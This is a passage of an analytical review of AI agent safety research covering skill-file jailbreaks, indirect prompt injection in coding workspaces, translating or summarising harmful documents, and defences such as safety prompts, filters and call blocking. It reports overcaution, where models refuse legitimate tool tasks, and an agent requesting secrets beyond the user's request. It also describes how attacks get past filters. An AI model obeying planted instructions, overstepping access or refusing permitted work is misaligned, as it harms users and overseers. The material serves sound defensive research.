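*Poisoned Skills* (Manjusha and Emani, 2026) tested a question-answering agent that takes its system prompt from a skill file, using seven open-weight models and giving each 270 forbidden questions. With a harmless one-line file, the models answered 0.5% of the questions. With a file that contained jailbreak text, they answered 45% on average, ranging from 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 69% for Gemma-4-26B. Two ways of disguising the attack further did not raise the average.

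The experiment shows that a jailbreak can work from a skill file. It doesn't measure how much the file's authority contributes, because Manjusha and Emani didn't test the same jailbreak text in the user's message. Their agent had no tools and answered one question at a time. An automatic classifier judged the answers, without a check against human ratings. Many real agents start with only a skill's name and description in the system prompt and read the rest when they need the skill. Instructions that arrive later may influence the agent less.

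*HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, studied skills that users install in order to misuse them. These skills describe how to do something that providers' policies forbid or restrict, such as fraud or unreviewed medical advice, and don't have to trick the model. Across six models, the average harm score was 0.27 when the user made a harmful request without the skill and 0.47 when the skill was installed. It rose to 0.76 when the harmful aim was stated only in the skill and not in the user's request.

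That last increase is the most direct evidence here that a bland message helps the attack, because the skill was present in both conditions. But the output changed too. A model working from the skill alone may repeat much more of its content than one answering a specific question, which could raise the score even if the model were no more willing to comply.

Such skills are easy to find. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to classify 98,440 skills from two public registries, and it labelled 4.9% as harmful. In a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the skills it had flagged were not harmful, so the true share may be lower.

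### When someone else wrote the file

The user can also be the victim, if a stranger has planted instructions in a file that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, planted an instruction to run a harmless test script in 100 real software projects. They then asked a coding agent built on gpt-oss-120b to explain each project. They divide the attack success rate into two factors:

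$$\text{ASR} = R \times C$$

Here $R$ is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the planted file, and $C$ is the share of those sessions in which it obeys the instruction. When the instruction was in the README, agents in the least modular projects opened the file in 92% of sessions and obeyed in 48% of those, for a success rate of 44%. The success rate was 27% in the most modular projects, mainly because the agents obeyed less often. When Day and colleagues planted the instruction in source files instead, the success rate fell from 38% at the second folder level to 8.5% at the fourth, largely because the agents opened fewer of the deeper files.

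A user who wants the agent to work on a harmful file names the file, so $R$ is close to 1. Burying the file or limiting what the agent reads can protect a user from a stranger, but neither does much to stop a user who is making the harmful request.

An agent may also ignore a stranger's instruction because it has nothing to do with the task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from recognising a threat, because a keyword search would count both as refusals. In its tests, Qwen sometimes rejected the planted step as irrelevant, but Gemini did not. *SkillHarm* (2026) attributes many failed attacks to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file. This accidental protection disappears when the user is the attacker, because working on the harmful file is then the task.

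Files from strangers are still a serious problem for recent agents. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), malicious skills caused the intended harm in 61% to 89% of tests on one task collection, depending on the kind of harm and the agent. The agents included Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Luna. The agents also completed the user's task in 50% to 72% of tests, so a victim might see the expected result and suspect nothing.

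### Remedies for one case and for both

Both kinds of attack exploit some of the same weaknesses. A model reads instructions and file contents as one stream of text, may give a file more authority than the file's author should have, and seldom reconsiders a task once it has begun. But an agent can detect a stranger's instruction by noticing that it conflicts with what the user wants, and there is no such conflict when the user supplies the harmful file.

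This limits any remedy that ranks instructions by their source. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example, a policy that tells the agent that only the system prompt and the user's message have authority and that skill files are mere documentation. Day and colleagues tested a simpler rule in the project's own instruction file, which told the agent not to run scripts found in the project. The rule cut their attack's success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 sessions in each condition.

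Neither rule would stop the office agent from finishing the threatening letter, because the user's message has genuine authority and asks for this. Ranking helps when a user installs a jailbreak as a skill, because the skill doesn't get a developer's authority. But the user already has enough authority to make a bland request to complete a file.

*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that filters looking for instructions hidden in data can't work on skills, because a skill consists entirely of instructions. This applies whoever wrote the skill.

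A remedy that covers both cases has to check the content and the likely result of the work. Saha and colleagues added an instruction to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. In the setting with several files, the instruction lowered compliance by about 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models they tested, but barely changed it for Qwen3-235B. Ding and colleagues tried a similar instruction on 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed in all three runs. Opus then failed half of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate fell from 98% to 84% and EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, still failed every task.

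The result for Saha and colleagues' instruction covers only malicious projects, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would make an agent refuse legitimate work. Security researchers, for example, need to open, repair and run malicious code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding agent much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. A check at the start also can't cover files that the agent downloads or creates later, so the agent would have to repeat the check as it works.

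## Summaries and translations of harmful documents

A user can also give an agent a finished harmful document and ask only for a summary or a translation. Suppose the letter in the office agent's folder contains a complete threat, and the user wants it in Polish. The agent doesn't have to invent anything, and translation is one of the most common tasks people give a language model.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "in-content harm" for cases where a model carries out a harmless task on harmful material from the user and produces harmful output. A task is harmful if the instruction itself breaks the provider's rules, whatever material comes with it. By that test, a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, but "Translate this document" is harmless even if the document contains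 those instructions. A model that refuses only when it recognises a harmful task won't prevent in-content harm, because the harm is only in the material.

### Llama 2 refused translations more often than summaries

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*. They used known attacks to make two open models answer harmful requests, and kept 6,985 of the answers as harmful documents. They then gave each document to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 under eight conditions. Seven conditions included an ordinary instruction, such as to summarise the document, translate it into Chinese or restore its capital letters, and the eighth had no instruction.

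The smaller model summarised 26% of the documents and translated 8%. The larger one summarised 29% and translated 10%. With no instruction, the smaller model responded to 12% without refusing, so asking for a summary made it more likely to engage with a document and asking for a translation made it less likely.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Developers make models useful with large collections of ordinary language tasks, including summaries of long documents, while safety training has mostly used short questions. Wu and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for tool-call arguments. Fu and colleagues' explanation fits their finding that Llama 2 refused long harmful documents less often than short ones in most of the tasks. But it doesn't explain the low rate for translation, which is also a standard task in those collections.

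The order of the tasks also affected compliance. When the smaller model summarised a document first, its translation rate rose from 8% to 29%. Starting with a translation request lowered compliance on most other tasks. Fu and colleagues also raised compliance by starting with a harmless document, so the model had probably fallen into a pattern of complying rather than simply getting used to the harmful text.

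They reported the same ranking for Gemini Pro, but the size of the gap depended on how they ran the test. When they put 100 documents through one long chat, Gemini summarised 28 and translated 4. With a new chat for each document, it summarised 42 and translated 39. In the long chat, its earlier refusals probably made later ones more likely. The new chats are a better guide to how it treated a single request, and they show almost no gap.

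All these figures measure refusals, not harm, because Fu and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as processed. Gemini sometimes refused in Chinese, which a list of such phrases could easily miss.

### Nine ordinary tasks and nine models

Chu and colleagues instead scored how harmful the output was. They generated answers to harmful questions with a model that complies with every request, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged across ten categories such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. These answers averaged about 311 tokens. Two people checked 400 of them and agreed that all were harmful.

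Each of nine models received every text with nine different tasks and gave 12,213 responses in total. In translation, polishing and summary, nearly all the content comes from the user. Extension, explanation and story writing mix the user's content with the model's own. The other three tasks rely more on the model. In two of them, it has to write posts about an invented ethnic group, on the text's topic or in its style, and in the third it has to give advice on spreading the content to the public. These tasks may not all be harmless, since a request to imitate a hateful text about an ethnic group already suggests a hateful result.

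The study has two main measures. The first, the harmful response number per knowledge piece (K-HRN), counts how many of the nine tasks led to harmful output for a given text. The second, the harmful response rate per task (T-HRR), is the share of texts for which a given task did so. If $h_{ij}$ is 1 when text $i$ with task $j$ gives harmful output and 0 when it doesn't, then for $N$ texts

$$\text{K-HRN}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{9} h_{ij}, \qquad \text{T-HRR}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{ij}$$

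Suppose a model is asked to translate, summarise and extend each of two texts, A and B. It gives harmful output when it translates either text and when it summarises A, but in no other case. Text A produces two harmful responses and text B produces one, an average of 1.5 per text. The rates of harmful output are 100% for translation, 50% for summary and zero for extension, which also add up to 1.5 because both measures divide the same three harmful responses by two texts.

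The nine models produced harmful output for an average of 51.2% of the texts when asked to translate them, 40.0% when asked to summarize them and 26.8% when asked to extend them. Qwen3, an open model, had much higher rates for all three tasks.

| Task | Average of nine models | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Chinese | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Summary | 40.0% | 74.0% |
| Explanation with examples | 35.2% | 77.2% |
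| Story based on the text | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Polishing | 31.9% | 41.6% |
| Extension | 26.8% | 43.3% |
| Advice on spreading the content | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Posts in the same style | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| Posts on the same topic | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful tasks per text, out of nine | 2.49 | 3.94 |

Qwen3's average count was 3.942. Llama 3's was 0.178, which means about one in fifty of its responses was harmful. (Chu and colleagues also give Llama 3 an average rate of 4.3% per task, which implies a count of about 0.39. Their figures for the ten categories add up to 0.178, so the 4.3% is probably wrong.) Graphic violence made up 7% of the texts but accounted for about 60% of Llama 3's harmful responses.

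Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.195 harmful tasks per text, compared with 1.905 for GPT-4 Turbo. About half of the increase comes from the two violence categories, which contain only 15% of the texts. The classifier's definition of violence covers any depiction of death or injury, which would include war reporting and crime fiction, so some of these responses may not be harmful.

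The classifier agreed with human raters on about 80% of 600 sampled responses. That is accurate enough to separate Qwen3 from Llama 3, but small differences between models or tasks mean little. Using artificial texts seems to be less of a problem. Chu and colleagues compared 184 real forum posts with rewritten versions, and each model's counts were nearly the same for both.

### Why the two studies rank the tasks differently

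In 2023, Llama 2 summarized harmful documents more often than it translated them, but in 2026, translations were more often harmful than summaries. The simplest explanation is that the two studies measured different things.

A summary can describe a text without repeating it, while a translation has to reproduce the whole text, including whatever a classifier reacts to. In one response that Chu and colleagues print, the model described the text as using racist slurs to demean people, partly blanked out the slurs and advised against using them. The human raters and the classifier both counted this as harmless. Under Fu and colleagues' scoring, it would have counted as processed, because the model didn't refuse.

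Qwen3's results fit this explanation. It gave harmful output for 96% of the translations, so it probably refused few of them. Its rate for summaries was lower, at 74%, but that may be because the summaries were milder, not because it refused more often. However, when Fu and colleagues scored the harm in Llama 2's output, summaries ranked among the most harmful, so milder summaries may not explain the whole difference.

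The results also depend on which models were tested. Fu and colleagues took their main results from two versions of Llama 2 and left out several other models because those models processed nearly everything. Chu and colleagues' average includes models that rarely refuse, and for those models the content of the output largely determines the ranking.

### Asking the model to check the material first

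Chu and colleagues also investigated why models carry on with harmful text, using six of the nine models and the 94 hate texts. In one experiment, they asked for translations with and without an instruction to first check whether the text was a violation. With the check, the rate of harmful translations was below 5% for five models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 28%. The models' actions matched their own verdicts in more than 93% of cases.

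Chu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise harmful text but don't always do so, and become "unwitting accomplices". Another possibility is that the models had registered the harm but treated translation as allowed, and that the instruction to check implied it wasn't allowed. Rodríguez and colleagues similarly found that models with tools often carried out requests they internally registered as harmful. The translation experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also contained no harmless texts, so it doesn't show how many legitimate translations the check would block.

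Many real documents are only partly harmful. To imitate this, Chu and colleagues built texts of about 1,000 tokens from ten passages and varied how many were harmful. Cutting the harmful share from 100% to 10% raised the rate of harmful translations by 29 to 49 percentage points in four of the six models. The fully harmful texts consisted of ten copies of one passage, and this unusual format may explain some of the rise. However, the repetition doesn't seem to have made refusals more likely, since GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell by 30 points when the researchers replaced copies with different harmful passages.

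Llama 3's low score of 0.178 applies to short texts that are harmful throughout, and it is a poor guide to how the model would treat a long report with one harmful page. When Chu and colleagues placed one harmful passage among four harmless ones, Llama 3's rate of harmful translations reached 80% in the worst arrangement. Most of the outside filters they tested also missed many harmful passages in mixed texts.

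Limiting a model to the user's material had a similar effect. Chu and colleagues asked for posts about an invented character, based either on the hate text alone or on the text and the model's own knowledge. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote no harmful posts in either case. The other four models wrote them more often when limited to the text, by 9 points for Gemma and 32 for GPT-4 Turbo. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from the user. Another possible explanation is that a model with more freedom can move further from the hateful source.

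### What the output adds

A summary or translation of a harmful document doesn't necessarily add harm, because the user already has the source text. The added harm depends on what the output lets the user, or anyone they send it to, do that they couldn't do before.

A summary usually contains less information than the document the user already has. It can still help someone by extracting a few usable steps from a long, rambling manual, but it usually just saves them time. A translation keeps the content and makes it available to new readers. Chu and colleagues give the example of a French translation of an English text about ways to bully people, which French-speaking communities could then read. How much harm this adds depends on what those readers could already find in French and whether ordinary translation software would have been enough.

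Extending a harmful document can add the most harm, because the model can supply steps or arguments that the source lacks. Extension had the lowest harm rate of the three tasks, so ranking them by harm rate could nearly reverse their order by added harm.

Chu and colleagues used a small language model to score each harmful response from 1 to 5 for groundedness, meaning how closely it was based on the user's text. Translations averaged 4.94 and extensions 4.84, so most of the harmful extensions seem to have repeated or developed material already in that text. GPT-5.2's extensions had the lowest average, at 4.14, and probably contained more of the model's own material.

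Groundedness is a poor measure of added harm because a response could repeat a page of the user's text, add one dangerous step and still score close to 5. To find the added harm, researchers would have to compare each output with its source and judge only what was new or newly usable.

When asked for posts in the style of the text, Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful ones for 41% of the texts, with an average groundedness of only 1.78. Most of that content therefore evidently came from the model itself. This result is easy to miss because the average for this task was only 9.5%.

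### Refusing or complying

Chu and colleagues argue that models should refuse, and compare them with human translators. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, even though translation itself is morally neutral. They also cite the case of Mehanna, a Massachusetts man whom a US court convicted of material support for al-Qaeda. His conduct included translating extremist books and videos into English.

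The argument is strongest for material such as weapon instructions, because a translation could give a dangerous capability to people who couldn't read the original. A translator who knows what such a text is for shares some responsibility for what readers do with it, and it seems reasonable to hold an automated translator to a similar standard.

A human translator usually knows something about the client and the purpose, while a model may have only the document and a one-line request. The same request to translate the same threatening letter into Polish could come from the person who wrote it or from someone who received it and wants to show it to the police in Warsaw.

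Many people have good reasons to work with harmful text. A content moderator can't judge a post in a language she doesn't read until someone translates it. A journalist may need to report what an extremist group tells its followers, and a researcher may need summaries of thousands of its messages. Courts need exact translations of threats, because a softened version could mislead them about what the defendant wrote.

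Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal doesn't arise in their study because the texts are so severe. It may still be a problem, because severe texts are the ones that moderators and courts are most likely to handle, and a refusal denies these users help that carries little risk.

A moderator who needs to know what a post is about can often use a summary that describes the threats or slurs without repeating them, but a court needs the actual wording. A model can't translate a harmful document properly without reproducing the harm, so the decision to translate depends much more on who the user is and why they want it than the decision to summarize does.

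### What developers' rules allow

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, a model should follow instructions from users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version of the spec prohibits sexual content involving minors even when the user provides the text and wants it transformed. For restricted content, including hazardous information and sensitive personal data, a model may transform text the user provides but may not write such content itself. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't list any change to the rules on transformations, but they mention a few small changes without specifying them.

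Chu and colleagues excluded sexual content involving minors from their texts, so they left out the clearest case in which OpenAI's rules forbid a translation. GPT-5.2 may have translated some of the other texts because OpenAI intended it to. That could be part of the reason it scored worse than GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than the February 2025 rules.

Permission to transform a text doesn't cover everything GPT-5.2 did. Extending a text requires new content, and GPT-5.2 produced harmful extensions for 35% of the texts. The permission may not cover some translations either. The 2025 Model Spec lists self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do by following a request, and about a sixth of Chu and colleagues' texts were in the self-harm instructions category. Translating such a text gives someone the instructions even if the model didn't write them.

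Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model's intended values and behaviour. It starts from the character Anthropic wants the model to have, not from a list of content categories, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on that character. Chu and colleagues tested no Claude model, so their results don't show how Anthropic's approach works in practice when a user supplies a harmful document.

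### When the output goes to another tool or agent

In a chat, the exchange can end once the user reads the summary. The office agent may instead email the summary, save it to a memory that later sessions load, or pass it to a second agent that plans the next task. Fu et al. and Chu et al. tested only chat requests and evaluated only the outputs, so their results don't show how often a harmful summary leads to a harmful action.

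The main concern is that the next agent may not recognise that the text it receives is harmful. A manual for defrauding pensioners may be obvious from its title and tone, but a short summary could drop both and keep the plan as a list of calls to make and accounts to open. The next agent would then receive something close to the reworded requests in the ICML study, where models refused less often when the harmful aim appeared only as a set of operations.

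A summary can also make the danger clearer. If it begins by identifying the document as a guide to fraud, the second agent gets a plainer warning than it might have found in forty pages of source text. To test whether summaries do more to hide the danger or reveal it, researchers could give a second agent the source, a summary, or a summary with a label describing the source, followed by the same request in each case. Comparing how often the agent makes forbidden tool calls would show how much the summary concealed and whether the label made up for it.

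The closest evidence so far comes from agents that divide up a task. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm far more often when it received GPT-5's subtasks than when it received the user's instruction. But subtasks are instructions, and an agent may treat a summary as background information, so a summary could have a smaller effect. Saving the summary to memory might increase the effect if the agent, in a later session, treats it as its own notes and trusts it more than it would trust a file from the user.

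An agent may also handle many documents in one session, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the order could affect which ones it translates. Llama 2 translated more harmful documents after it had complied with an earlier task, and Gemini Pro refused more of them in one long chat than in separate chats. If current agents behave in either way, whether the office agent translates the threatening letter might depend on which files it opened earlier that day. Chu and colleagues sent every text as a separate request, so their results would not show any such effect.

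## Defences and what they cost

Suppose a user tells the office agent to finish the letter in the folder and email it to a former colleague. The letter is the half-written threat. The agent reads the file, writes the missing lines, saves the result, sends it, and reports in the chat that the letter was sent. A developer can place checks at six points in this process.

| Where the check stands | What it can examine | What can get past it |
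|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's message | A bland message about a harmful file |
| The file | The text that the reading tool returns | Harm that the agent adds later |
| The argument | The text the model writes into a call | Encoded text, and harm that lies in the action |
| The call against a policy | The tool, its arguments and the user's permissions | Harmful text in a permitted call |
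| The sequence of calls | Earlier calls and their results | Work split over several sessions or accounts |
| The output | The final chat answer | Everything the agent has already saved or sent |

The user's request is bland, so a check on it finds nothing. A check on the file includes the threat, but the text would be the same if a victim had asked for help with a police report. Chu and colleagues also found that filters detect less when the harmful text is a small part of a long document.

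Once the agent writes the letter into a tool call, a check on the call's arguments can examine the finished threat, including the new lines. A policy that lets staff email former colleagues allows the call. A check on the sequence of calls could connect the threat in the file with a message to the person it names, a connection that no single call reveals. Checking the chat answer is too late, because nobody can recall the email by then.

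Developers can ask the model itself to do the checking, run a separate filter, enforce fixed rules in software, or train the model to refuse.

### Instructions that tell the model to check

An extra instruction in the prompt is the easiest defence to add, and it worked very well against the 2024 attack. Wu and colleagues told the model to check whether a tool was safe before calling it, and to write an apology in the argument if the tool was harmful.

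| Place of the note | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| End of the user's message | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| End of the tool description | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The note gave the models a way to refuse inside a forced call. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o complied mainly because it had lost the option to refuse. Placing the note in the tool description may have worked better for GPT-4o because the harmful request was also there, or because models give tool definitions more authority.

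However, the attacker writes the tool description in this attack and has no reason to include a safety note, so the provider would have to add one to every tool its customers define, including weather lookups. Wu and colleagues didn't test the note on harmless tools, so the rate of wrongful refusals is unknown. They also didn't try changing the attack to get around the note.

Liu and colleagues tested ordinary defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, using 50 harmful requests. They compared their own tool-based attack with two others, one that uses a single message and one that rewrites requests in classical Chinese. These are the attack success rates:

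| Defence | Single message | Classical Chinese | Tool-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Length limit | 64% | 82% | 96% |
| Less random word choice (temperature 0) | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 50% | 56% | 82% |
| Second model screens the input | 56% | 86% | 96% |
| All four | 40% | 44% | 78% |

The reminder accounted for most of the drop in the tool-based attack's success, and adding the other three defences lowered it by only another 4 points, or two requests. The second model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judged whether each input was a jailbreak attempt. It helped much more against the single-message attack than against the tool-based one, probably because the tool-based attack spreads its intent over tool definitions and earlier exchanges.

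The attack could try each request up to nine times. With all four defences on, it used an average of 3.48 tries per request, up from 1.42. If the 11 requests that failed used all nine tries, the 39 that succeeded took about 1.9 each, compared with about 1.3 without defences. The defences therefore seem to have stopped some requests completely and barely delayed the rest.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a longer instruction specifically against tool-based attacks, called FCGuard (Function-Calling Guard). It tells the model to check the whole exchange for harmful intent, including tool definitions, arguments, tool results and earlier messages. It also lists common pretexts, such as a security exercise or a claim of special authorisation.

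| Model | 2024 attack | With FCGuard | 2026 attack | With FCGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 4% | 100% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 44% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

FCGuard nearly eliminated the 2026 attack on some models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had complied with almost every request without it. This suggests that these two models could recognise the attack once prompted to look for it. FCGuard hardly affected the attack on other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same instruction and still complied with 92% of requests.

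The zeros come from an unusually favourable test. Liu and colleagues wrote the instruction with their own attack in mind, and its list of pretexts includes the one the attack uses. They did not redesign the attack to avoid the list. They call FCGuard a prototype and leave open whether it would resist an adapted attack.

Both GPT models refused more harmless tasks with FCGuard. On 258 simple, harmless tool tasks, GPT-5.4 refused none without FCGuard and 14 with it. On AgentHarm's 176 harmless tasks, which resemble harmful ones, its refusals rose from 18 to 40. GPT-4o's refusals rose from none to 2 on the simple tasks and from none to 13 on the AgentHarm ones, yet the 2026 attack still succeeded against it 84% of the time. There are no such refusal figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, so the protection they gained may have come with many more wrongful refusals.

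Instructions also have uneven effects when the user makes a harmful request without a jailbreak. Nawal and colleagues gave their page-fetching models a safety warning in the system prompt and a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls. Across six models, the average share of harmful requests that led to a call fell from 57% to 43%. Hermes-3-8B's rate dropped from 79% to 43%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 70% to 72%.

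### Separate filters

A separate filter doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, tested eight defences on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks were designed to make an agent call a malicious tool whose code would delete a database table. Most of this work is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, but it is useful here because it reports the defences' false alarms.

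Four of the defences used a small language model built to detect risks to examine different parts of the exchange. The table shows how often each defence flagged attacks and how often it flagged the 172 harmless tasks.

| What the filter examined | Attack in the request | Attack in the tool definitions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The tools' descriptions and code | 22% | 100% | 22% |
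| Whether the tools suited the request | 100% | 40–43% | 47% |
| Whether the chosen call suited the request | 41–93% | 8–76% | 11–13% |

The first two filters each detected attacks only when the attack text was in the part they checked. When the attack was in the request, the tool filter flagged 22% of cases, the same as its false alarm rate, so those flags did not help identify attacks. The filter that compared tools with requests did worse, flagging poisoned tools less often than clean ones. Dolcetti and colleagues suspect that it was poorly suited to tool definitions because it was trained on ordinary prose.

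The request filter's perfect result comes from an easy test. Every attack placed in the request used the same blatant wording, and the harmless requests came from a standard test of tool calling. A request like "Finish the letter in my folder" contains much less for a filter to detect. The test also had only 172 harmless tasks, and a filter with a real false alarm rate of 1.7% would raise no alarms on that many tasks about 5% of the time.

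Two of the other defences worked well against attacks through tool definitions. The first added a secret code to the name of every approved tool, so that software could reject any call without a valid code. It caught every successful call to the malicious tool. In harmless tasks, it wrongly rejected 1% to 3% of calls for three models, but 50% for Llama 3.2 3B, because that model couldn't copy the codes accurately. The second defence used a language model to rewrite each tool's description from its source code, which reduced the success rate of both tool-definition attacks to zero.

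Neither defence would do much against a tool-use jailbreak. When the attacker is the customer who defines the tools, the secret code only confirms that the customer approved them. Rewriting descriptions requires the tool's source code, which model providers don't normally receive. In the example of the threatening letter, every tool is genuine and works exactly as described.

A filter can also learn to detect a request's topic instead of its harmfulness. Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activations to flag harmful calls before they ran. The classifiers separated harmful from neutral requests almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple classifier that used only short character sequences from the request did about as well. The neutral requests no longer contained the harmful topics, so either classifier could succeed by recognising the topic.

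Nawal and colleagues then tried harmless requests about the same topics, such as asking the agent to fact-check a page or explain how to protect people from a danger. The activation classifier flagged 91% to 100% of them. After retraining on such examples, both kinds of classifier caught more than 98% of harmful calls with a 5% false alarm rate. However, GPT-4o had written all the new harmless examples, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise its style, and requests from real users could be harder to classify.

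### What a false alarm rate means at scale

A filter with a low false alarm rate can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent service handles 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. The filter flags 90 harmful calls and 3,996 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 45 is correct.

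More generally, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are harmful, $t$ is the share of harmful calls that the filter catches, and $f$ is its false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harmful calls are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on $f$ than on $t$. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful calls, only 2.4% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, with 90% of harmful calls still caught, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one harmless call in 1,100.

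The burden depends on what the developer does with flagged calls. Blocking them all would interrupt legitimate work 3,996 times. Having a person review all 4,086 flags, at one minute each, would take 68 hours and find 90 harmful calls. The agent would also have to wait for the review before sending an email, or the check would come too late.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they make many calls per task. If each call had an independent 4% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten calls would trigger at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰). In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as security research and content moderation, so most users would notice little while some would find the agent almost unusable.

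A second filter that examines only the flagged calls could help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave 81 harmful calls and about 160 harmless ones flagged, so roughly a third of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss nine harmful calls that the first filter caught. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a harmless call that triggers one filter is likely to trigger another.

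### Blocking forbidden calls

Software can also enforce fixed rules without asking a model whether a call looks harmful. In the GAP study, Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs without monitoring, runs in which software silently recorded forbidden calls, and runs in which it blocked them. In the blocking runs, the software also removed any personal details that matched certain patterns from tool results.

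With the neutral system prompt, this defence reduced leaks for all six models, by between 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31 (GLM-4.7). A leak means that the agent attempted a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its answer. When the system prompt told models to check authorisation first, the reductions were only 2 to 13 points, largely because there were fewer leaks to prevent.

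Many leaks remained even with blocking. GLM-4.7 leaked data in 57% of its neutral-prompt runs across all three kinds of run. If it leaked equally often in the two kinds without blocking, its leak rate was about 67% in those and 36% with blocking. Permitted calls may explain some of the remaining leaks, because the mock tools returned all their data whatever the query, and only the pattern-matching could then remove personal details.

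Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 points, although the study could easily have missed a true drop of less than about 10 points.

The design made a deterrent effect almost impossible to find. The software gave models no sign of the blocking until it denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. A model that stopped after one denial therefore got the same score as one that kept trying. Counting attempts after the first denial would better test whether models respond to blocking.

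The rules also caught some calls made for legitimate requests. Models broke a rule in 147 of 3,887 such runs, or 3.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none. The rate was below 2% with the neutral and safety prompts, and 7.7% with the prompt that encouraged tool use.

The 3.8% probably overstates how much legitimate work the rules would have prevented, because not all of these cases are false alarms in the usual sense. In one run, the user asked only to check a single setting. DeepSeek looked it up, then made a second call that requested the entire configuration, including secrets. The user had done nothing wrong, but the rule correctly prohibited that call, and blocking it would not have interfered with the user's request.

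Rules of this kind suit harms that someone can define in advance, such as opening patient records without permission. Each field in the study needed five or six rules, specifying who may call which tool with which arguments. Such rules are much less useful against the threatening letter, where the harm is in the wording of an otherwise permitted email. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules also apply to each call separately, so the chains of harmless-looking calls in STAC could get past them.

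Blocking a tool call doesn't necessarily prevent a harmful answer. Mistral-7B, one of the seven models that Nawal and colleagues tested, fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training. Across all seven models, answers given without a call added an average of 11 percentage points to the rate of harmful responses. In these cases the model didn't attempt a call, but a model whose call the software had blocked could respond in the same way. A defence that checks calls therefore needs to check the chat answer as well.

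### Training on tool use

Wu and colleagues suggested giving tool calls as much safety training as chat, but warned that this would require new training data and might make tool calls less accurate. In *ToolSafety*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training set for this purpose, with 14,290 examples covering 2,441 tools. In some examples, the user makes an openly harmful request. In others, the request is harmless but a tool returns harmful content, either immediately or after several calls. Every example ends in a refusal or another safe response.

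They combined these with about 200,000 ordinary tool-use examples to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To test whether the models would stop partway through a task, they inserted harmful text into the second, third, fourth or fifth tool result. Llama refused 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the step, and Qwen refused 93% to 100%. When trained on ToolAlign, an earlier safety dataset, Llama refused 9% to 18% of the time and Qwen refused 26% to 50%.

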